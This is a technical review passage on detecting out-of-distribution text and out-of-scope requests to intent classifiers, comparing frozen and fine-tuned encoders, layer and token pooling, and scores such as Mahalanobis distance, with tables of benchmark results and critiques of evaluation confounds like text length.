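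On CLINC150 with 25% of the intents known, the method reached an overall accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 76.5% for ordinary training followed by LOF. Flagging every request as unknown would have scored 80%. With 75% of the intents known, the method's lead was smaller, at 88.1% to 86.3%.

An extra label can also make the classifier recognise only the kinds of out-of-scope examples it was trained on. In *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained such a classifier on real out-of-scope requests from several datasets. It caught 93% of new requests with the same unsupported intents, but only 33% of requests from other domains. A second detector, which lowered the classifier's confidence when a request was far from the valid training requests or close to a known out-of-scope one, caught 81% of the first group and 71% of the second.

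### DROID

*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa et al., 2025) trains a small network on top of two frozen encoders. One is the Universal Sentence Encoder, a general-purpose model. The other is a transformer adapted to assistant requests, without labels, by training it to recover sentences from corrupted versions. The network, which has about 1.5 million trainable parameters, combines the two embeddings and assigns either a known intent or the out-of-scope label. The artificial outliers used in training are mixed embeddings and questions from SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset. The system also rejects any request whose top probability is below 0.7.

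With 75% of the intents known, DROID's F1 on the unknown class is well above that of DA-ADB, the strongest earlier method in the comparison:

| Dataset | DA-ADB | DROID |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 86.0 | 92.5 |
| BANKING77 | 69.4 | 91.2 |
| StackOverflow | 74.6 | 90.1 |

The comparison may not be fair, because Rashwan and colleagues added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope requests to the test sets of all three datasets. The baselines on BANKING77 and StackOverflow were probably not tested on these requests, since the scores listed for adaptive boundaries are within a point of those Zhang and colleagues reported without them. Most of the added requests have nothing to do with banking or programming, so they should be easy to detect. If DA-ADB detected all of them on BANKING77 and performed the same as before on the rest, its F1 would rise from 69% to about 88%, assuming equal precision and recall.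 That would account for most of DROID's lead.

A more serious concern is that DROID may have been trained on labelled examples of the intents it was later tested on as unknown. The paper's dataset summary lists requests from the held-out intents among the unknown training examples. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the system, also reports using "unselected intents" as out-of-scope examples in training and validation. Training on such examples can produce high detection rates, as Qian and colleagues' 93% shows.

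The same comparison suggests that some of the older results are fragile. In it, the nearest-neighbour contrastive method has an F1 of 7.2% on StackOverflow with 75% of the intents known, whereas Zhou, Liu and Qiu had reported 74.2%. All four methods that used LOF scored below 35% on this test, which suggests that the problem was the LOF threshold rather than the embeddings.

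## Frozen encoders compared with fine-tuned ones

Most of the methods above train the encoder on the task data, on the assumption that this makes unfamiliar text easier to detect. Uppaal and colleagues tested that assumption by leaving the encoder unchanged. A frozen RoBERTa cannot sort newsgroup posts by subject, but its embeddings can still be used to compute distance scores.

### Text from other datasets

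Uppaal and colleagues compared a frozen RoBERTa Base with three versions that they fine-tuned for ten epochs. One used cross-entropy alone, and another added the supervised contrastive loss. The third began with task-adaptive pretraining, which continued RoBERTa's masked-word prediction for three epochs on the task's own text. They also reran Zhou and colleagues' contrastive objective. The table gives FPR95 (%) for Mahalanobis distance with 20 Newsgroups as the ID data.

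| OOD text | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive pretraining | Supervised contrastive | Zhou and colleagues' objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| MNLI | 0 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| RTE | 0 | 28.5 | 35.2 | 24.8 | 31.2 |
| IMDB | 1.2 | 20.6 | 15.9 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Multi30K | 0 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| NewsCategory | 0 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 | 38.3 |
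| CLINC150 | 0 | 18.9 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 0.5 |

The frozen model averaged 0.2%, while the three fine-tuned versions averaged between 18.5% and 20.0%. Zhou and colleagues' objective averaged 15.5%. It was nearly perfect on film-review excerpts, captions and assistant requests, but worse than plain cross-entropy on three of the other four datasets. The frozen model did about as well with nearest-neighbour distance as with Mahalanobis distance, scoring 0% on six datasets and 1.9% on IMDB.

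The gap was wider for a background shift. With IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 0.4% on the frozen model, compared with 61.8% after cross-entropy fine-tuning, 68.3% with task-adaptive pretraining and 80.0% with the supervised contrastive loss. The choice of score also mattered more here, as nearest-neighbour distance on the frozen model had an FPR95 of 21.0%.

### New classes from the same source

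The ranking reversed on a near shift. Uppaal and colleagues divided the NewsCategory classes into an ID group and an OOD group, keeping near-duplicates such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" on the same side. With Mahalanobis distance, the frozen model's AUROC was 55.0%, barely better than guessing, and its FPR95 was 93.9%. Cross-entropy fine-tuning raised AUROC to about 88% and cut FPR95 to about 47%. (The main results list identical figures for cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss, probably by mistake, but the epoch-by-epoch results agree to within about a point.)

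The frozen model fails partly because of the detection score. Nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 81.6% on the same frozen embeddings and 92.5% after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues also got a large gain from relative Mahalanobis distance on a frozen BERT, which suggests that frozen embeddings can contain more information about new classes than plain Mahalanobis distance uses.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) describes a more extreme case, using features from small frozen decoder-only models. With ordinary tweets as ID and hateful ones as OOD, a distance score had an AUROC of 44.4%, while a simple classifier trained on labelled examples got 64.4% from the same features. The centre of the hateful tweets was farther from the ID reference, but the hateful tweets clustered so tightly around their own centre that many were closer to the reference than a typical ordinary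 tweet was.

### One cluster for the domain or one for each class

Uppaal and colleagues attribute both results to how the embeddings are arranged. In the frozen model, the class means of 20 Newsgroups are only 1.5° apart on average, while a typical post lies 4.3° from its own class mean. The classes therefore overlap almost completely and form a single cluster. Text from another dataset forms a separate cluster, which makes it easy to detect.

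Fine-tuning splits the single cluster into one cluster per subject. After one epoch of cross-entropy training, the class means are about 90° apart, and posts lie 20–24° from their own class mean. By the tenth epoch, posts lie only 14° from that mean. An RTE sentence pair belongs to none of these subjects, but the network still moves it towards the ones it most resembles. It tends to land between their clusters, sometimes close enough to one to be mistaken for ID.

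Fine-tuning helps detect HuffPost stories from new classes because it separates the known classes. The frozen model puts known and new classes in the same cluster, so the angle to the nearest class mean is on average only 0.14° larger for a story from a new class than for one from a known class. One epoch of cross-entropy training increases this difference to 12–13°. The known stories spread out around their class means, but the means move from 3° apart to almost 90° apart, which leaves space between them where stories from new classes can fall.

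However, average angles cannot be the whole explanation. For RTE, the same gap grew from 26.6° after one epoch to 29.7° after ten, yet FPR95 got worse. FPR95 depends mostly on the OOD texts closest to a known class, and some of these can move closer even as the average gap grows.

### How detection changes during training

The table shows Mahalanobis distance during cross-entropy fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

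| ID and OOD data | FPR95, frozen | Accuracy, epoch 1 | FPR95, epoch 1 | Accuracy, epoch 10 | FPR95, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 0 | 79.1 | 22.1 | 85.8 | 28.5 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 0.4 | 93.8 | 25.4 | 93.9 | 61.8 |
| NewsCategory, held-out classes | 93.9 | 74.5 | 62.6 | 89.0 | 47.9 |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, which means ending fine-tuning before detection has deteriorated too far. This works well for the IMDB classifier, since nine further epochs add only 0.1 points of accuracy and more than double FPR95. It works poorly for 20 Newsgroups, where stopping after one epoch loses 6.7 points of accuracy and most of the damage to detection has already happened. On NewsCategory, stopping early makes both accuracy and detection worse. A developer therefore has to know which kind of shift to expect before choosing when to stop.

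The decline affects distance scores but not MSP. On 20 Newsgroups against RTE, MSP's AUROC rose from 75.7% to 83.3% over the ten epochs, but it was still well below the 94.5% of Mahalanobis distance.

Another way to preserve the frozen embeddings is to train only the classification head, the layers on top of the encoder. On 20 Newsgroups, accuracy reached only about 61% after 100 epochs of this training, even with task-adaptive pretraining, whereas fine-tuning the whole network reached 86% in ten. The head has to separate classes whose embeddings overlap almost completely. The opening token's embedding may also be a poor input for the head, because RoBERTa's pretraining has no objective that makes it summarise the text. A head trained on a different embedding might do better.

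### A test across eight pairs

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found the same reversal on a wider set of tests. Four dataset pairs had a background shift. They were drawn from the two film-review datasets and from two collections of online comments labelled as toxic or not, one from Twitter and one from Wikipedia (Jigsaw). The other four pairs had a semantic shift, where the OOD texts came from the same source as the ID texts but belonged to new classes. The table gives FPR95 (%) for Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa Base, averaged over five runs, and the average text length in tokens.

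| ID data | OOD data | Length, ID / OOD | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 19 / 230 | 0.01 | 91.3 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 230 / 19 | 1.5 | 47.8 |
| Twitter | Jigsaw | 17 / 68 | 44.4 | 88.5 |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | 68 / 17 | 73.7 | 96.3 |
| NewsCategory | New classes | 30 / 29 | 90.1 | 58.2 |
| AG News | New classes | 23 / 21 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| ROSTD | Out-of-scope requests | 7 / 7 | 31.3 | 1.1 |
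| CLINC150 | Out-of-scope requests | 8 / 9 | 73.3 | 12.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the harm that fine-tuning does to the detection of background shifts to the loss of general linguistic information that the classification task doesn't need. To test this, they saved copies of RoBERTa at several points during fine-tuning on SST-2 and trained two small classifiers on the embeddings from each copy. One predicted sentence length, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both became less accurate as fine-tuning continued, and the detection of IMDB reviews as out-of-distribution also declined.

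This is only a correlation, so they also tried to preserve the pretrained features during fine-tuning. An optimiser designed to limit forgetting reduced the mean FPR95 on background shifts from 81.0% to 78.4%, and a higher learning rate for the head reduced it to 76.2%. Training the head first and then the whole network reduced it most, to 60.3%, but raised the mean on semantic shifts from 33.9% to 41.6%. These results support the explanation, though all three methods remained far above the frozen model's 29.9% on background shifts.

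Whether the change is harmful depends on what the detector is for. Arora and colleagues found that an SST-2 classifier labels most IMDB reviews correctly. Ignoring the difference between long and short reviews is therefore mostly an advantage if the aim is to reject only text that the classifier can't label correctly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can still make predictions on text like the IMDB reviews, but argue for rejecting it where mistakes have serious consequences.

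### Length and format as clues

The main objection to the near-perfect results is that the datasets differ in ways that have little to do with meaning. Chen and colleagues report an average length of 289 tokens for 20 Newsgroups posts, 48 for RTE, 30 for NewsCategory, 19 for SST-2, 13 for Multi30K and 9 for CLINC150's out-of-scope requests. Uppaal and colleagues cut texts off at 256 tokens, which preserves most of this difference. Newsgroup posts can also contain header lines, quoted replies and signatures, and many IMDB reviews contain HTML line-break tags. A rule that flagged every text under about 50 tokens might do very well on several of these pairs, but neither paper reports such a baseline.

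Chen and colleagues' results give the objection considerable support. In the table above, the frozen model is almost perfect when one dataset's texts are 12 times as long as the other's, mediocre when they are four times as long, and usually poor when the lengths match. Chen and colleagues also tested unrelated datasets as OOD text. The frozen model's mean FPR95 was 0.01% with 20 Newsgroups as ID, but 35.8% with SST-2 as ID and nearly the same OOD datasets, most of which have texts about as short as SST-2's. The OOD texts were as unrelated to film reviews as to newsgroup posts, so their unrelatedness alone cannot explain the near-perfect result with 20 Newsgroups.

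Differences in length don't fully explain the results either. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and are not much shorter than newsgroup posts, yet Uppaal and colleagues' frozen model accepted only 1.2% of them as in-distribution. In ROSTD, valid and out-of-scope requests both average seven tokens, and the frozen model still had an AUROC of 95.2%.

In *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) found that a large difference in length between ID and OOD text does not guarantee detection. They used BERT Base, with HuffPost's politics and entertainment news as ID data, and compared the opening-token embedding with features describing attention, which is how strongly BERT links each pair of tokens. The table gives FPR95 (%) for Mahalanobis distance.

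| OOD text | Embedding, frozen | Embedding, fine-tuned | Attention features, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 70.4 | 85.2 | 11.2 |
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 44.5 | 20.8 | 90.8 |
| HuffPost business news | 87.8 | 42.4 | 92.1 |

The attention features respond mainly to the structure of a text. They picked out rambling, oddly punctuated reviews but missed CNN and Daily Mail items whose length and sentence structure resembled HuffPost's. The embeddings responded more to topic, and the reviews they missed were closest to news stories about films. Pollano and colleagues estimated the covariance from only 1,000 texts, which may have weakened Mahalanobis distance, but nearest-neighbour distance on the frozen embeddings did even worse on IMDB (87.5%). Frozen encoders therefore do not reliably detect far shifts, and the clues they provide vary from model to model.

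Saghir came closest to a controlled test of the effect of length, using frozen decoder-only models. Texts were sorted into bins by token count, and equal numbers of ID and OOD texts were drawn from each bin. On a set of text messages with spam as OOD, the effect of this matching varied by score. One score's AUROC fell from 91.9% to 53.0%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from length or from which messages remained after matching. Another score fell only from 89.0% to 82.8%, and a third rose from 82.8% to 84.8%.

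Matching by length is seriously limited because it can use only lengths that occur in both groups. For the third score, it kept 30% of the messages. Newsgroup posts and CLINC150 requests overlap so little in length that hardly any would remain. Researchers could instead remove headers and tags, cut every text to the same short length, and check whether the frozen model still has an advantage.

Two studies of other tasks offer further checks. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which examines how language models judge sources, used regression to find the direction in the embeddings that best tracks length. Removing that direction lowered a classifier's mean AUROC across domains from 92% to 79%, so the classifier had learned more than length, at least as far as a single direction can capture length. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) trained a simple classifier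 on 27 surface features, such as word length and punctuation rates, without any information about which words appeared. It separated human from machine-written text with an F1 of 0.83 to 0.997. A similar baseline would take very little compute to run on the usual OOD pairs. Likelihood scores need the same scrutiny, since *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) found that raw likelihoods can be higher for text from another dataset than for ID text.

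### Getting both accuracy and detection

Chen and colleagues' remedy, GNOME, keeps a frozen copy of the encoder next to the fine-tuned classifier. It computes a Mahalanobis distance in each model, d₁ and d₂, standardises both, and takes the average:

s(x) = ½ · [(d₁ − m₁)/σ₁ + (d₂ − m₂)/σ₂]

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on ID validation texts. A text that is six standard deviations above average in the frozen model and average in the fine-tuned one scores 3. Without standardisation, the model with the larger distances would dominate the score. The method needs no OOD examples. The table compares it with other options, all using Mahalanobis distance, by mean FPR95 (%) over the four pairs of each kind.

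| Detector | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with cross-entropy | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| Two fine-tuned models, scores added | 81.4 | 30.8 |
| Head trained first, then whole network | 60.3 | 41.6 |
| Fine-tuned with margin loss | 51.7 | 37.6 |
| Frozen | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| GNOME | 36.9 | 36.1 |

GNOME comes close to the better model on each kind of shift, and adding a second fine-tuned model does not have the same effect. GNOME requires running two encoders on every text, but so does using the frozen detector, because the system still needs a fine-tuned model to assign labels. Averaging also weakens a signal that only one model detects. On NewsCategory, for example, GNOME accepted 64.8% of stories from new classes, while the fine-tuned model alone accepted 58.2%.

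If running a second encoder takes too much compute, the margin loss gives the best average of the single-model options, but its benefits vary. With 20 Newsgroups as ID and unrelated datasets as OOD, Chen and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 18.5% with the margin loss and 15.8% with cross-entropy. Zhou and colleagues' averages, from the larger RoBERTa and a slightly different set of OOD data, imply an FPR95 of at most about 6% for the margin loss.

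A frozen RoBERTa is of little use to an assistant whose unsupported requests mostly fall within its own domain. On CLINC150, the fine-tuned model accepted 12.3% of out-of-scope requests and GNOME accepted 14.9%. The frozen model is more useful when documents from other sources are likely to appear and rejecting them is worth losing some correct labels.

The frozen encoder can be a different model from the classifier, but a larger one is not always better. Frozen RoBERTa Large did worse than frozen RoBERTa Base on both kinds of shift, with mean FPR95s of 58.7% and 83.6%. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, found that detection improved with size in frozen Qwen3 models, a newer decoder-only family, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They fitted the detectors without ID labels.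 As the models grew, plain Mahalanobis distance came to perform as well as a more elaborate detector that learns the local shape of the ID embeddings. For a system that already runs the 4-billion-parameter model, even the elaborate detector adds only about 5.4 milliseconds per text.

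## Which layers and tokens carry the signal

Most of the distance scores so far use one vector per text, usually the opening token's vector in the last layer. A transformer produces a vector for each token at every layer. BERT Base has 12 layers, so a ten-token request yields 120 vectors of 768 numbers each. Researchers have to pick from these vectors or summarise them to get a single distance score.

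OOD detectors usually use the last layer because it feeds the classification head. However, fine-tuning shapes that layer to separate the known labels, and earlier layers tend to keep more information about wording and grammar. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three language models on a broad set of embedding tasks, which did not include OOD detection. In nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer outperformed the last one.

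### What averaging can hide

Averaging a text's token vectors is the simplest way to summarize them, but it can hide a single unusual token. Suppose that, along one direction, the tokens of in-distribution texts vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A new text has 19 ordinary tokens and one at 6. Its expected average is 6/20 = 0.3. Averages of 20 ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the text is only about 1.3 standard deviations from the mean. In a text of 100 tokens, the same outlier would shift the average by just 0.6 standard deviations.

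Averaging can also lose information about which tokens occur together. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate them.

In a real transformer, each layer mixes information between tokens, so an odd word also changes the vectors of the words around it, and the average probably moves more than in these examples.

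### Distances from every layer, without labels

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, avoid choosing a layer. They average the token vectors within each layer, fit one mean and one covariance per layer to all the ID texts, and compute a new text's squared Mahalanobis distance in each layer. They need no ID labels because each layer has a single mean. The 12 distances M₁ to M₁₂ become the input of a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around examples of a single kind. The score is a weighted sum:

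s(x) = w₁M₁(x) + … + w₁₂M₁₂(x)

Xu and colleagues in effect treat the layers as uncorrelated, so they need 12 covariance matrices with 7 million entries in total. Concatenating the layers would give a 9,216-dimensional vector and a single covariance matrix with 85 million entries.

Two optional fine-tuning steps also work without task labels. One continues masked-word prediction on the ID text. The other trains the model to tell ID texts from an equal number of sentences from Wikipedia and books, which stand in for OOD text. The table gives AUROC (%). When SST was the ID data, the OOD texts came from 20 Newsgroups, RTE, SNLI and Multi30K. For CLINC150, the OOD texts were the dataset's own out-of-scope requests.

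| Input to the one-class detector | BERT, SST | RoBERTa, SST | BERT, CLINC150 | RoBERTa, CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors from the best single layer | 92.7 | 89.8 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| Vectors averaged over layers | 81.8 | 91.0 | 62.9 | 57.1 |
| Euclidean distance in each layer | 90.1 | 99.5 | 55.3 | 56.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance in each layer | 93.3 | 99.8 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| Same, after masked-word prediction | 93.6 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 80.1 |
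| Same, after the ID-or-public-text task | 97.0 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| Same, after both steps | 98.1 | 99.9 | 82.1 | 84.4 |

The first row overstates how well the single-layer detectors perform, because Xu and colleagues used the test results to pick the best layer. The best layer also varied by dataset. For BERT's first token, it was layer 12 on SST and layer 7 on CLINC150.

On CLINC150, the detector using 12 distances flagged a request about solving algebraic equations that the detector using a single BERT layer had accepted, apparently because it began like many valid requests ("can you tell me how to"). Both detectors missed a question about the best oil for chicken, which resembles the supported requests about recipes. The best AUROC of 84.4% is well below the 98.4% that Podolskiy and colleagues reached with a RoBERTa fine-tuned on intent labels, so the method is most useful when no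 labels exist.

### Averaging over tokens and layers

Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a simpler summary for fine-tuned classifiers. They average all n token vectors in each layer, then average the results over all L layers:

h = (1/L) · sum over layers l of [(1/n) · sum over tokens j of h_{l,j}]

The comparison kept the Mahalanobis score fixed and changed only the embedding. The table gives FPR95 (%) for RoBERTa Base, averaged over several unrelated OOD datasets and five runs.

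| Tokens | Layers | SST-2 | IMDB | TREC-10 | 20 Newsgroups | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Last | 48.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| All | Last | 41.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| Opening | All | 34.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 13.3 |
| All | All | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

Each change alone lowers the mean by only 3–4 points, but together they lower it by 14. The combined result is also better than the 12.5% that Chen and colleagues measured for Zhou and colleagues' margin loss, and it requires no change to training. Adding up separate Mahalanobis distances from each layer, with averaged tokens, did almost as well (3.8%) but required a covariance matrix for every layer.

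To find out what additional information the new embedding contained, Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict linguistic properties from the embeddings of the SST-2 model. Accuracy rose on all ten properties, by far the most on sentence length, where it went from 48.6% to 91.3%. For the tense of the main verb, it rose only from 84.0% to 88.5%.

Part of the improvement in detection probably comes from differences in length. With SST-2 as ID, AUROC rose from 69.9% to 97.6% on IMDB reviews, which are about 12 times as long as SST-2 excerpts. It rose only from 75.5% to 82.3% on customer reviews of products, which are about as long as the excerpts. Detection of near shifts barely improved, with AUROC rising from 83.4% to 83.8% on new NewsCategory classes and from 97.6% to 97.9% on CLINC150.

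### Combining scores instead of embeddings

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) computes an ordinary OOD score in each layer and then looks for unusual patterns across the layers. For scores that depend on the class, the procedure has three steps:

1. Score every training text in every layer against its own class, which gives each text a list of layer scores.
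2. For each class, train an anomaly detector on these lists. One option is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats texts that soon end up alone as unusual.
3. Score a new text against every class in the same way and keep the lowest result.

None of this uses OOD examples. The experiments covered more than 180 pairs of datasets in four languages. The ID datasets in the listed pairs have up to 77 classes. The table gives mean AUROC (%), and the last column shows what a developer could achieve by knowing in advance which layer would work best for each pair.

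| Score | Last layer | Embeddings averaged over layers | Layer scores averaged | Isolation forest | Best layer in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 92 | 80 | 74 | 94 | 95 |
| Cosine similarity | 92 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 97 |
| Data depth | 66 | 74 | 84 | 89 | 90 |

The isolation forest improved all three scores and came within three points of the best layer. Another combination, cosine similarity in each layer followed by data depth across the layers, scored even higher, at 99%. However, it was the best of 15 combinations on the test data, so selection may have inflated its score.

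Averaging embeddings over layers made Mahalanobis distance worse in the 2023 work, but Chen and colleagues found a large improvement. The conflict may come from the covariance matrix, since Chen and colleagues use one for all classes and the 2023 work uses a separate one for each class. In a dataset with 77 intents, each intent has too few texts to estimate its own matrix well. Neither work tests this explanation.

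### Changes between layers

The methods above all need ID text to build a reference. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, need only the fine-tuned model's weights. Their score, BLOOD, measures how strongly a tiny change to a text's vector in one layer would alter its vector in the next. If J is the matrix of all the partial derivatives between the two layers, the score is the sum of its squared entries. Computing the whole matrix is slow, so they estimate the sum from random vectors v and w:

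‖J‖² ≈ average of (wᵀJv)² over 50 random pairs

The BLOOD score tends to be lower for ID text. Jelenić and colleagues found that training mainly changes the part of the embedding space that ID texts occupy, and makes the steps between layers smoother there. BLOOD outperformed other methods that use only the model's weights, but it detected background shifts better than semantic ones.

### Structure in the attention maps

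Pollano and colleagues use the attention weights between tokens instead of the token vectors. Each of BERT Base's 144 attention heads produces a table of how strongly every token attends to every other. For each head, they treat the tokens as points and set the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the larger of their two attention weights. They then connect the points in order of distance and record when separate groups merge and when loops appear and close.

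For three tokens A, B and C, if the larger attention weight is 0.7 between A and B, 0.4 between B and C, and 0.1 between A and C, the distances are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A and B merge at 0.3, and C joins them at 0.6. Three different words with the same attention weights would give the same record, which explains why the method is sensitive to sentence structure but not to topic.

With HuffPost politics and entertainment news as the in-distribution (ID) data, the attention features flagged most IMDB reviews as out-of-distribution but missed most news items from other sources and sections. In one typical miss, the nearest ID match for a news item about a dust storm in Belarus was a story about cuts to foreign food aid. Fine-tuning barely changed these results.

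### Attention pooling in AP-OOD

AP-OOD replaces the plain average over tokens with a weighted one. It starts from the fact that squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared deviations along a set of directions wⱼ. For each direction, it computes a separate average of the token vectors z₁ to z_S, with weights

aₛ = exp(β zₛ · wⱼ) / [exp(β z₁ · wⱼ) + … + exp(β z_S · wⱼ)]

It pools the ID training tokens in the same way to get a reference point, and learns the directions from ID text while the transformer stays frozen. Every token gets equal weight when β is 0, and a larger β gives more weight to tokens that point along wⱼ. In the earlier example of 20 tokens, suppose the 19 ordinary ones are at 0 and wⱼ is 1. The outlier at 6 then moves the pooled value to 0.3 with β = 0, to 3.1 with β = 0.5 and to 5.7 with β = 1.

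Hofmann and colleagues tested the method mainly on two models that generate text. On a summariser trained on the XSUM news dataset, with OOD texts from other news sources, Reddit posts and dialogues, mean FPR95 fell from 27.8% for the best earlier method to 4.7%. On an English–French translation model trained on WMT15, it fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%. The earlier method for summarisation learns a compact region around averaged ID embeddings, while the one for translation uses the probability of the generated translation, so neither comparison isolates the effect of replacing the average.

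Ordinary Mahalanobis distance on averaged input tokens is a better comparison for that purpose, and it had an FPR95 of 39.7% on the summarisation test. AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 58.6% with β set to 0, compared with 4.0% at β = 0.25. Token-level information evidently matters a great deal in this task, but it isn't clear that single odd tokens are responsible. When Hofmann and colleagues inspected the attention weights on generated summaries, they found it hard to trace a text's unfamiliarity to one token or a few.

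AP-OOD could also work for text classifiers, since it needs only token vectors from an encoder and no generated output, but the size of the improvement may differ. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on only one classifier, which sorts recordings of machine sounds. FPR95 there fell from 36.4% with MSP to 22.4% with AP-OOD. The method doesn't use class labels, which help considerably when unsupported requests resemble supported ones. Its main version trains on ID text alone, but Hofmann and colleagues chose β and other settings using a separate set of outlier texts, which a developer may not have.

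### Does the layer matter more than the distance?

For text from unrelated sources, the choice of layer matters more than the choice between Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity. In the large 2023 comparison, both scores averaged 92% on the last layer, and moving to the best layer added 3 and 5 points, respectively. A score badly matched to the layer can perform much worse. Data depth reached only 66% on the last layer, compared with 90% on the best one. Both choices also mattered in Chen and colleagues' results. On the same last-layer vectors, the local outlier factor had a mean FPR95 of 44.9% and Mahalanobis distance had 17.4%. Averaging over tokens and layers reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 3.1%.

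For unsupported requests in a familiar style, the choice of distance measure appears to matter more than the choice of layer. When Xu and colleagues replaced Euclidean with Mahalanobis distance in all 12 layers, AUROC on CLINC150 rose by more than 21 points for both BERT and RoBERTa. No single layer of either model exceeded 65% AUROC. Once RoBERTa had learned the intents from labelled data, averaging over its tokens and layers added only 0.3 points.

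## Tests with unsupported requests and held-out intents

When supported and unsupported inputs are both requests to a virtual assistant, they lack most of the easy clues that separate one dataset from another. In CLINC150, valid and out-of-scope requests are about equally short and share much of their vocabulary. A single word can decide whether the assistant supports a request. For example, there is an intent for checking the balance of credit card rewards, but "what is the cashback rate for my credit card" is out of scope. In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) had a language model sort these requests using written descriptions of the intents, and the model assigned this one to the rewards balance intent.

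A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 98.4% on CLINC150. Other experiments had less favourable results, partly because they set the threshold differently and partly because their unsupported requests were more similar to the supported ones.

### How CLINC150's out-of-scope requests were written

Larson and colleagues obtained these requests from crowd workers. Some were mistakes, in which a worker tried to write a request for one of the 150 intents but wrote one that matched none of them. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts about topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with no more than four requests per prompt. Only about 69% of the prompted requests were out of scope, so people who knew all the intents had to check them carefully.

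The training, validation and test sets use different prompts for out-of-scope requests, so a detector can't do well just by memorizing a prompt's topic. For in-scope requests, Larson and colleagues kept each worker's requests in a single set, because a classifier could otherwise be tested on phrasings very close to those it had learned from the same person.

### Three ways to reject a request

Larson and colleagues compared three methods:

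- A threshold on the classifier's confidence, which needs no out-of-scope training requests.
- An extra, 151st label, which the classifier learns from out-of-scope examples.
- A separate binary classifier, which first decides whether a request is in scope and passes only accepted requests to the intent classifier.

The binary classifier had 15,000 valid training requests but only 250 out-of-scope ones. To balance them, Larson and colleagues either cut the valid requests to 1,000 or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the out-of-scope group. Each cell below gives accuracy on valid requests, then recall on out-of-scope requests, as percentages. The MLP is a small neural network on top of Universal Sentence Encoder embeddings, and Rasa is a platform for building assistants.

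| Method | Out-of-scope training requests | Bag-of-words | Rasa | MLP | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | 88.2 / 18.0 | 90.9 / 31.2 | 93.4 / 49.1 | 96.2 / 52.3 |
| Extra label | 100 | 91.0 / 14.5 | 91.5 / 45.3 | 93.5 / 47.4 | 96.9 / 40.3 |
| Extra label | 250 | 90.1 / 29.8 | 90.9 / 66.0 | 94.1 / 53.9 | 96.7 / 59.2 |
| Binary, fewer valid requests | 250 | 88.4 / 32.2 | 87.5 / 37.7 | 90.1 / 52.8 | 94.4 / 46.5 |
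| Binary, with Wikipedia | 250 | 89.3 / 37.7 | not tested | 92.9 / 32.4 | 96.0 / 40.4 |

With a threshold, BERT labelled 96.2% of valid requests correctly but caught only 52.3% of out-of-scope ones. When BERT was instead trained with an extra label for out-of-scope requests, adding 150 examples of them raised its recall by 19 points. The best result, Rasa's 66.0%, still missed about a third of out-of-scope requests. Training the binary classifier on Wikipedia sentences reduced recall for the two strongest models, perhaps because they learned to recognise encyclopedic prose instead of unsupported requests.

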